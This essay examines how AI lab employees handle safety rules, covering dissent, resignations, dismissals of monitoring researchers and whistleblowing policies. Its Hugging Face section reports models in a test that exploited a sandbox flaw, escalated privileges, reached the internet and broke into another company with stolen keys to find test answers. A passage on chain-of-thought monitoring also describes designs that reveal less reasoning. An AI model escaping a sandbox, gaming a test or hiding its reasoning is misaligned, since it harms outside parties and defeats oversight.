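Such doubts can be reasonable. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Widespread misuse did not follow, and a few years later OpenAI gave the public free access to far more capable models. An employee who remembers this has some evidence that people exaggerate the dangers. But a rule against rare disasters will look unnecessary most of the time, even if it is badly needed. If carelessness causes a catastrophe in 1 launch out of 50, a careless lab still has about an 82% chance of getting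 through 10 launches without one.

Labs may also attract people who think the risk is low. Suppose 100 researchers honestly estimate the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and their answers average 10%. If only those who answered below 5% take jobs at a lab, its staff will agree that the risk is low and may mistake their agreement for evidence that they are right. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfident founders among the reasons AI companies may take too little care. Other people join a lab, particularly Anthropic, because they think the risk is high, so selection can work in both directions.

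Staff can also take one danger seriously and doubt another. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), the engineer Calvin French-Owen gives a mostly favourable account of his time there. He saw many colleagues working on safety, but more on practical dangers such as abuse, bioweapons and self-harm than on theoretical ones such as power-seeking AI. Someone with these priorities might test a model carefully for bioweapons risk but treat a test for power-seeking as a formality.

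### Staying and keeping quiet

An employee who believes the danger is real may decide she can do more about it by keeping her job than by objecting. James Thomson, an American official who left the government in 1966, called this the "effectiveness trap" in a 1968 Atlantic article about the Vietnam War. Officials who doubted the war kept quiet about one decision so that colleagues would listen to them about the next, but then they had the same reason to keep quiet about that one.

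Speaking up did not always help. George Ball, a senior official, argued openly against escalating the war, and according to Thomson his colleagues came to treat him as their in-house devil's advocate. This let Ball feel he had done his duty and the others feel they had heard the opposing case. Experiments that Kroll and colleagues cite suggest that a devil's advocate has little effect when others see the dissent as part of a procedure.

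The effectiveness trap is hard to document at an AI lab because people who keep quiet leave no record. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, is a partial example, though he was never silent. He wrote in 2019 that the company's new for-profit arm had worried him at first. He had come to accept it partly because so many colleagues had raised the same concerns, and he thought the outcome was "ultimately" a matter of culture. But if everyone is reassured by everyone else's concern, nobody may act on it. Brundage stayed until October 2024, and left partly to be more independent and publish more freely.

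Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a letter he posted online, he said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the company, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any particular rule. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. His letter is evidence that someone can share his employer's purpose, work on safety every day and still find it hard to act on his values, but outsiders can learn little from it about how Anthropic applies its rules.

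Staying can still be the right choice. Robinson conceded that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for changes, and a lab that lost everyone with doubts would hardly be safer. An employee can partly protect herself from the trap by deciding in advance what would make her object. Otherwise, she can keep putting off her objections to save her influence for something more important.

### Keeping up with rivals

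Staff can apply similar reasoning to a whole lab. They can argue that if a careful lab slows down, a less careful one may take the lead, so the careful lab should stay near the front even if it has to accept risks it would otherwise avoid. The argument may be sound if the lab really is more careful and its own speed doesn't push its rivals to go faster.

Employees at several labs may now each believe that their own lab should stay ahead, but they can't all be right. The history of the labs gives some reason to doubt this belief. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they didn't trust Google with advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because of their own concerns about safety. Whatever else they achieved, both groups added a competitor to the race.

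The argument also has no obvious limit. A lab could use it to defend a slightly shorter test or a much more dangerous model, as long as a rival seemed likely to do worse. To prevent this, the lab would have to state in advance when it would stop even if its rivals carried on. Anthropic did so in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, by promising to pause.

### Rewriting the rule

Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026. Rewriting the policy differs from the routes described so far because it removes the rule, so nobody has to break it.

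Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models, and that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company believed that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic had also found that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and doubted that a single company could meet the strictest security requirements. In its new policy, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised public risk reports and a published set of safety goals. It would still delay development, but only if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

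Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had read a draft of the policy. He told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment that causes alarm. The old thresholds were meant to provide such a moment. A simpler objection is that a promise to pause matters most when a lab has the most to lose by pausing. If Anthropic needn't pause unless it has the lead, the promise no longer applies when competition is fiercest.

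In a narrow sense, the rewrite closed a gap between Anthropic's rules and its leaders' intentions. If the leaders would never have paused alone, the old promise to do so misled everyone who relied on it. It also gave staff a reason to conclude that a model fell just short of a threshold, because crossing it would have required a pause that their managers didn't want. Staff may test more honestly under a rule that the company intends to keep.

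But Anthropic closed the gap by changing the rule to fit what it wanted to do, which may have moved the rule further from its original purpose. Outsiders will also find it harder to spot when the company departs from that purpose. If Anthropic had continued training without adequate safeguards under the old policy, an employee could have reported a breach. Under the new policy, the company could be entitled to do the same thing after considering the decision and explaining it in a risk report.

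Kroll and colleagues describe a more alarming case at Silicon Valley Bank. When a stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, its risk department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run by its depositors destroyed it. Anthropic was much more open about its rewrite, announcing what it was dropping and why. An earlier change in May 2025 looks worse. Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude some theft by insiders, about a week before announcing that the standard was in effect. The new wording may have been more realistic, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or excusing itself from meeting it.

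### Interviews with staff

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. The companies had published principles and hired people to apply them, but the principles often had little effect on products. Ethics staff struggled to get attention from teams that organised their work around launches. Managers judged progress by numbers, and ethical improvements were hard to count. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. They therefore took a personal risk when they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

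In 2022, other researchers interviewed 40 AI developers from around the world, recruited through LinkedIn. In the previous five years, 27 of them had been unsure what the ethical thing to do was with a dataset or model. Asked where they had gone or would go for help, 15 mentioned colleagues and 11 mentioned managers, while 9 said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned an ethics code, although nearly 100 exist for AI. Four developers had known what was right but felt unable to do it, and three of them left their team or company. Many interviewees blamed pressure to get products to market and incentives that favoured profit and reputation. One described colleagues who thought it might be unethical to hold back a model that could be saving lives.

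Both samples are small groups of volunteers, and the second set of interviews predates ChatGPT. Few of these people are likely to have worked under a safety framework like OpenAI's. But they describe the same pressure from launches that OpenAI's testers reported in 2024, and most weren't explaining a resignation. The answers about ethics codes also suggest that a written rule may have little influence unless colleagues bring it up, since developers most often ask colleagues.

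### What departures can't show

After Leike resigned, Fortune (2024) reported that several prominent insiders had left OpenAI and accused it of abandoning its principles. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* lists later departures from other labs: Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton from Anthropic, and Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind.

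However, people who resign in public are a self-selected group. Suppose five of a lab's 5,000 employees leave and publish essays about its recklessness. The public would see the same five essays whether nearly everyone else was content or 2,000 colleagues agreed but kept quiet. People who leave also have motives of their own. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, within two weeks. Robinson hired a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. Neither fact makes their claims false, and both men knew far more about OpenAI's safety work than their readers did. French-Owen had also left OpenAI, and his kinder account is no more likely to be typical.

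Evidence about the people who stay would be more useful. An outside body could survey all of a lab's staff anonymously about whether they had ever shortened a test and why, then compare the answers of those who later left with the rest. Records of how often bad test results had delayed a launch would be even more useful, because they wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of the company. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which suggests that some who stay are concerned too, but doesn't show how they behave when a test threatens a launch.

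Departures can also weaken the rules directly. If the people most likely to ask for another week of testing are the first to resign, those who remain will find it easier to agree to keep the original release date. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team within days of Leike's resignation and moved its work to other research groups.

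## What happens when staff are stricter about safety than their employer?

Leike, Robinson and others who left over safety wanted their employers to adopt stricter rules or keep their existing ones. An employee with this complaint usually can't stop a launch by herself, but she can leave or stay and argue.

Staff who are stricter about safety than their employer can leave or try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when a company, a political party or a state gets worse. He called leaving "exit" and used "voice" for any attempt to change the organisation, from a private complaint to a public protest. "Loyalty" is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, so it affects which of the two they choose.

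### What gives each option its force

Exit works by depriving the organisation of something it needs. If enough customers stop going to a shop, the owner notices the lost sales even if nobody complains. A lab notices a resignation if it can't easily replace the person, or if many people leave together. In November 2023, the mere threat of a mass exit reversed a decision by OpenAI's board. But Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively.

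Exit also offers no escape from a danger that threatens everyone, so a researcher who thinks her lab may cause a catastrophe is no safer after she resigns. Hirschman noticed the same problem with state schools. Parents who move their child to a private school still have to live among people whom the state schools educated. People in this position have a reason to stay and fight, or to leave and criticise from outside. They may also stay too long, because the worse the organisation gets, the more important it seems to have a sensible person inside it. For this last point, Hirschman drew on Thomson's account of the effectiveness trap.

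Employees who argue for stricter safety have influence partly because they might leave. Managers have little reason to listen to an employee who will never leave, and an employee who leaves at the first disappointment has no time to persuade anyone. Arguing should therefore work best for people who would prefer to stay but might leave. Loyalty keeps such people at the lab long enough to argue. Unvested shares also keep them there, but discourage them from arguing.

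### A pledge that Google's staff won

In 2017, Google began working for the US Defense Department on Project Maven, which used image recognition to find objects in drone footage. Many employees learned of it only in early 2018. That April, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later, Pichai published a set of AI principles in which Google promised not to build weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. He said Google would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

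The staff won mostly by speaking out, though a few resigned, which suggested that more could follow. It also helped that the contract was small for a company of Google's size, AI researchers were scarce, and the press was following the dispute closely. A protest against one of Google's main products would have been much harder to win.

In February 2025, Google deleted the weapons pledge. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post that there was global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Management had adopted the pledge as company policy, so it could drop the pledge without anyone else's consent. By then, staff also had less reason to feel secure. Google had announced 12,000 job cuts in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.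 Google said they had disrupted their colleagues' work.

Project Maven continued without Google. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, it later used a model made by Anthropic, which then had its own dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let its AI take part in autonomous "kill chains", in which a system finds and attacks targets without a human decision, because it thought the technology was not yet reliable enough. The Pentagon cancelled the contract and later reached an agreement with OpenAI. Google's protesters succeeded if they only wanted to avoid building the technology themselves, but at best they delayed the armed forces in getting it.

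Some Google staff have since looked for a more lasting way to apply pressure. A contributor to the online discussion *what if ai safety employees unionised* mentions a union drive over military contracts at DeepMind's London office, where staff have considered "research strikes". Unlike the weapons pledge, a union contract would bind management until it expired. It could require an employer to show good cause before dismissing someone, and could protect employees' vesting during a strike.

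### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest wave of staff pressure since Maven followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and the other was a more capable research model that it had made less likely to refuse requests. OpenAI ran both in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no contact with the outside world.

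The models found a previously unknown flaw in a server inside the sandbox, gave themselves greater privileges, and reached a machine with internet access. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes OpenAI's account, in which the models were extremely focused on solving the test and concluded that Hugging Face might store the solutions. They then used stolen passwords or keys and further flaws to enter the company's systems. Hundreds of AI agents took part. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and told the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

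OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better isolation and monitoring. California sued the company in November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state claimed that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab had identified.

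For many researchers, the attack made a theoretical danger concrete. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the industry was building AI too quickly, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished.

### A letter that a chief executive could sign

On 28 July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI systems automate AI research, progress could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted society to have the option of gaining more time, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for this. On an early version of the list, nearly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic, and almost a quarter of all signatories withheld their names.

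The petition's signatories did not ask any company to slow down, which may be why they included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Neither company had to change its own rules to agree.

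Asking the government for help made sense if a lab could do little by slowing down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, thought the world was in a "deadly race" that no individual company was willing to leave. But the letter was a weak test of staff power, because employees were mostly asking for something their managers said they wanted too.

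The letter probably had more effect on the employees themselves. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at another lab, signed it to help establish common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate. A researcher who worries alone may think her colleagues would find her alarmist. Once more than 1,000 people have signed, she knows many colleagues share her concern, and they know this about one another. Speaking up next time is then less risky.

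### A resignation and a coalition

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a long social media post. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

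Two colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

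If Marks is right, Anthropic's leaders are at least as worried as their staff, and the two groups disagree about whether a worried company should keep racing. A lab can't easily remove this kind of disagreement by hiring people who share its beliefs, because Coxon apparently shared them and drew a different conclusion.

His departure had an unusually strong effect because he also spoke out publicly, and because people inside the company confirmed some of what he said. One colleague wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," according to The Irish Times. Within days, some employees were urging senior executives to pause development. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay arguing that labs must improve their models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis quickly backed him. Altman also promised to give outside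 evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems.

Coxon does not deserve all the credit for this. METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in late August, and Coxon himself described it as a shock. Amodei may already have been planning his essay. The executives also gave up little by making these statements unless they acted on them. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training while they investigated their incidents, but on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

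Other employees wanted to use their influence without resigning. In the same week, Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged those who remained to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition addresses a weakness of the summer's protests, which relied on group chats and on individuals willing to sign a post. But no lab is publicly known to have changed a rule because of the coalition, and it has far less formal power than a recognised union.

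### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on keeping AI systems monitorable. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, co-authored by Wang, that urged labs to preserve the ability to monitor models this way.

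Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what happened next. In the summer of 2026, researchers at several labs were discussing new AI designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

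OpenAI asked METR to look into the Hugging Face attack and made Korbak its main technical contact. Mia Glaese, a vice-president responsible for safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, but Korbak worried that METR would see too little. METR hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

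On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked several employees, including the three researchers, to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

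OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information", not for raising concerns. Its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, according to The Indian Express (2026). They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

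The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she replied that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She also said she had opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem, which leaves it unclear what was. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term commercial interests.

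OpenAI has not said publicly what information the fired researchers mishandled, who received it or which written policy they broke. It cited a "pattern of misconduct" but did not describe it, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An employer may have legal reasons not to publish such details, and publishing them could reveal the secrets it was trying to protect. As of late November, no court, regulator or other independent body was publicly known to have made a finding on the dismissals.

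Some of the evidence fits OpenAI's account. Criticism was common inside the company, and its chief scientist had signed the July letter. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he could say so. If OpenAI had wanted to punish open criticism, it could have chosen from hundreds of other people. But it dismissed three people central to its work with outsiders and, by their account, gave them no written explanation. It had also dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

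Both accounts could be partly true. A company may find a real breach because it looked harder at people who had become a nuisance. OpenAI also questioned other employees about the leak, so its records could help settle this. If some of those employees had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, the breach alone wouldn't explain the dismissals. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if it dismissed everyone it caught doing the same thing, whatever their views on safety.

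The dismissals may discourage staff from speaking up even if they were justified. An employee who doesn't know what the three researchers did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to stay away from outside investigators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties, though he is not a neutral witness. OpenAI replied that it strongly supports open debate. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that it would have said so whether or not it was true, and argues that only credible signals, such as actions that require sacrifice, could reassure staff now.

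### Which rule should give way?

OpenAI's staff have a duty to keep its secrets. The company has also promised to cooperate with outside reviewers, who need information from staff to do their job. Often the two rules don't conflict, because a reviewer can check a test result without learning how the model works. But they can conflict when a reviewer asks whether people can still read a model's reasoning, because that depends on the model's design, which is among the things OpenAI most wants to keep secret.

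There are security and safety reasons for secrecy as well as commercial ones. Rivals and foreign governments want OpenAI's designs, and a few weeks before the dismissals the authorities arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms. A leak could also cause the harm that the three researchers wanted to prevent, because competitors who learn of a technique that makes models more powerful but harder to monitor may copy it. Pachocki said publicly that he feared a race towards such models.

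Managers know best what a secret is worth, but they have a conflict of interest because the review covers their own decisions. When they withhold a document, outsiders can't tell whether it contains a trade secret or an embarrassing mistake. Researchers like Korbak know what a reviewer needs to see, but they may underestimate how much a competitor could learn from a small hint, and they want the review to confirm their own concerns.

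This suggests giving the final say to someone who neither ran the project nor criticised it. An obvious candidate is the board's Safety and Security Committee, to which the three partly addressed their letter. Its part-time directors couldn't rule on every message, but they could approve written rules in advance and appoint someone to answer unclear questions within hours. They could also privately examine the evidence behind a disputed dismissal. Because the Foundation's board overlaps so much with the company's, critics might still want an outsider to check the committee's work.

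Clear rules wouldn't settle everything. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, including model architectures. Employees there at least know what they may share, but the exception covers the subject that worried Balesni most. OpenAI's new agreement with Apollo Research, one of its outside assessors, lets the assessors talk freely only to employees it has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule is also clear, but it's of little use to an employee concerned about her managers.

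### The case against staff pressure

Google's employees refused to do work that an elected government wanted, and a critic could reasonably ask why a few thousand unelected engineers should have a veto over their country's defence policy. Most of the public has no comparable influence over AI, and may care more than researchers do about cheaper medicine or keeping their jobs.

The labs' executives and investors are unelected too, so the objection that staff are unelected doesn't show that executives and investors should decide instead. But directors have legal duties, and a court can hold them responsible for breaking them. People who sign a petition aren't legally responsible in this way for what happens if the company does as they ask. This matters little when employees only refuse to do work they think is wrong, since anyone may do that, but it matters more when they use the fact that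 they are hard to replace to dictate what the whole company does, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. Anyone who thinks that revolt was a mistake should hesitate to give the same people more power in the hope that they will use it for safety.

Staff can also be wrong about the danger. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal judgement, and there is no accepted way to check it. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer for human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5%. The signatories of the July letter disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately pacing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. Hume's point about parties also applies, since members of a safety team may win their colleagues' approval by sounding more alarmed than the evidence warrants.

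Employees who are right about the danger may still choose the wrong remedy. Forcing one lab to slow down may only help its rivals. Labs that agree to slow down together may break competition law, according to people who spoke to the New York Times, and American labs worry about Chinese competitors. These problems are reasons to ask governments to act, as the signatories of the July letter did. They are weaker reasons to ignore a tester who says a particular model isn't ready, because she is reporting what she found and management can check it.

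*The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026) argues that staff can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can. An OpenAI team saw an early warning sign when it noticed agents exchanging messages before the Hugging Face attack, but this wasn't enough because the team didn't understand what it had seen.

The risk of leaks is the strongest reason for caution, because a leak can't be undone. The board can reject a mistaken petition, and the lab can replace employees who resign over a mistaken concern, but once an employee publishes a dangerous technique, other people can use it. Employees should therefore have much stronger evidence before revealing a secret publicly than before objecting inside the company. This concern applies much less to confidentially reporting a suspected breach to a regulator, especially where whistleblower law gives employees the right to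 do so.

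## Can staff report a breach without ruining themselves?

Whistleblower laws usually protect an employee who reports that her employer has broken the law. This works reasonably well for fraud or illegal dumping, but badly for AI labs, which wrote many of their most important safety rules themselves. An employee who reports a broken promise may be reporting something legal. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on safety promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. On average, the companies' public documents showed that they had done 53% of what they promised. The researchers note that voluntary promises carry no penalties, and that nobody had set up a way to monitor these.

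Suppose an engineer learns that colleagues skipped a biology test that her lab's safety framework requires before a launch. Nobody was hurt, the model is probably harmless, and as far as she knows no law mentions the test. She has $1 million in unvested shares. Whether she can safely report this depends on whom she tells and where she works.

### The Right to Warn letter

The current debate began in June 2024, a few weeks after the press revealed OpenAI's exit agreements. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account while government oversight was ineffective. But confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the companies that might be causing them. Ordinary whistleblower protection didn't help much, because it focuses on illegal activity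 and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

The signatories asked labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and never to take away anyone's vested shares for it. They wanted staff to have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to be allowed to discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. Their most contentious demand was that labs not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process, once one existed.

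Thirteen people signed the letter, including 11 current or former OpenAI employees. All four who still worked there signed anonymously. That fits the letter's claim that staff feared retaliation, although some may just have wanted to avoid attention.

### Reporting inside the lab

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Anthropic followed in December 2025 but published only its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). (AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that advises AI employees and campaigns for labs to publish these policies.) Google DeepMind had no public policy in November 2025 and had not explained why, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), although Google described its procedures to the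 institute in a survey. DeepMind's staff can use the general channels in Google's code of conduct and the helpline run by its parent company, Alphabet.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, contractors and anyone else working for OpenAI | Employees, directors and apparently research partners | Employees, temporary staff, vendors, contractors and interns |
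| What they may report | Misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns" | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Suspected breaches of the code or any other Google policy |
| Who receives it | Compliance team, if the usual channels fail | Responsible Scaling Officer | Managers, human resources, the ethics team or the helpline |
| Anonymity | Yes, and OpenAI can send questions back | Yes, through an outside provider | Yes, but the reporter has to check back for questions |
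| Route to the board | Compliance may escalate "as appropriate" | The officer reports serious cases and trends (2025 version of the scaling policy) | Staff may write to the Audit Committee about top executives |

If the engineer works at OpenAI, much depends on how the company classifies her report. In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an AI Safety Concern. The skipped test could be either, depending on whether someone skipped it deliberately, which she may have no way of knowing.

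When someone reports misconduct, an investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved, and the reporter should get an update within 30 days. When someone reports a safety concern, the Compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this check is not a formal investigation. The team may conclude that the right people made a business decision to skip the test, and take no further action.

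The softer procedure makes sense because researchers disagree all the time about which tests are worth running, and a lab that investigated every disagreement as an offence would get little done. But breaking a written rule is more than a difference of opinion. If the engineer reasonably believes the breach may have been deliberate, she should probably say so in her report.

Anthropic's policy fits her case better because it specifically covers suspected breaches of the framework. But reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps approve the company's risk assessment, so the engineer could be reporting to someone who approved the assessment without the missing test. Complaints about the officer go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. Anthropic has at least promised internal and external reviews of how the policy works, which AIWI says no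 other leading lab had done.

At Google DeepMind, the engineer could call the helpline, but it isn't clear from the code whether a breach of the Frontier Safety Framework counts as a breach of a Google policy.

The details of an anonymous report can also reveal who made it. OpenAI says it can't see the technical data that would identify someone who uses its Integrity Line. But if only four people knew about the skipped test, and one of them skipped it, a manager has three suspects. The engineer could hide her identity by making her report vaguer, but OpenAI may then be unable to investigate it.

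She also has to be careful about evidence. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include using unapproved communication channels and, unless the law protects it, taking documents outside the company's computer systems. If she copies the incomplete test record to her own laptop, she may give OpenAI a reason to dismiss her that is unrelated to her report.

All three companies forbid retaliation. However, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that employees usually can't enforce such promises in court. Anthropic's anti-retaliation policy is voluntary, and the company lists it in its *Voluntary Commitments*. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. OpenAI's definition of retaliation also excludes "performance management", so a manager who resented the report could give the engineer a bad review and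 call it honest feedback.

AIWI cites two figures on the danger of reporting internally. Of the people whose reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) succeeded in 2021, 75% had first told their employer. Of the retaliation cases the SEC documented, 95% involved people who had done so. Since most people report internally first, most victims of retaliation would come from that group even if it were no riskier. But if both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the rest: (95/75) ÷ (5/25) ≈ 6.3. This is a rough guide at best, because the first figure covers only successful reports. Some difference is likely, though, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

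### California makes some promises binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly solves the problem of legality. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a commitment in the framework can be illegal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report such a breach to the state's attorney general, another government body, or someone in the company with authority to investigate. Employees are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe there was a breach.

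The engineer therefore seems to have more protection than she thought, but much of that protection depends on which document contains the test. If OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for the test but the legally binding Frontier Governance Framework doesn't, the company could argue that skipping it broke no law. A lab that wanted to avoid this kind of report could move its strictest promises out of the binding document without obviously weakening either text.

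Vague wording causes a similar problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Many frameworks contained phrases like "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. A lab that promised only "appropriate" testing, for example, could say that a test it skipped wasn't appropriate for that model. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

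She would be better protected if the lab later published a report implying that it had run the test. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee may report one. But she may not gain this protection until the lab launches the model, when it is too late for the test to prevent anything.

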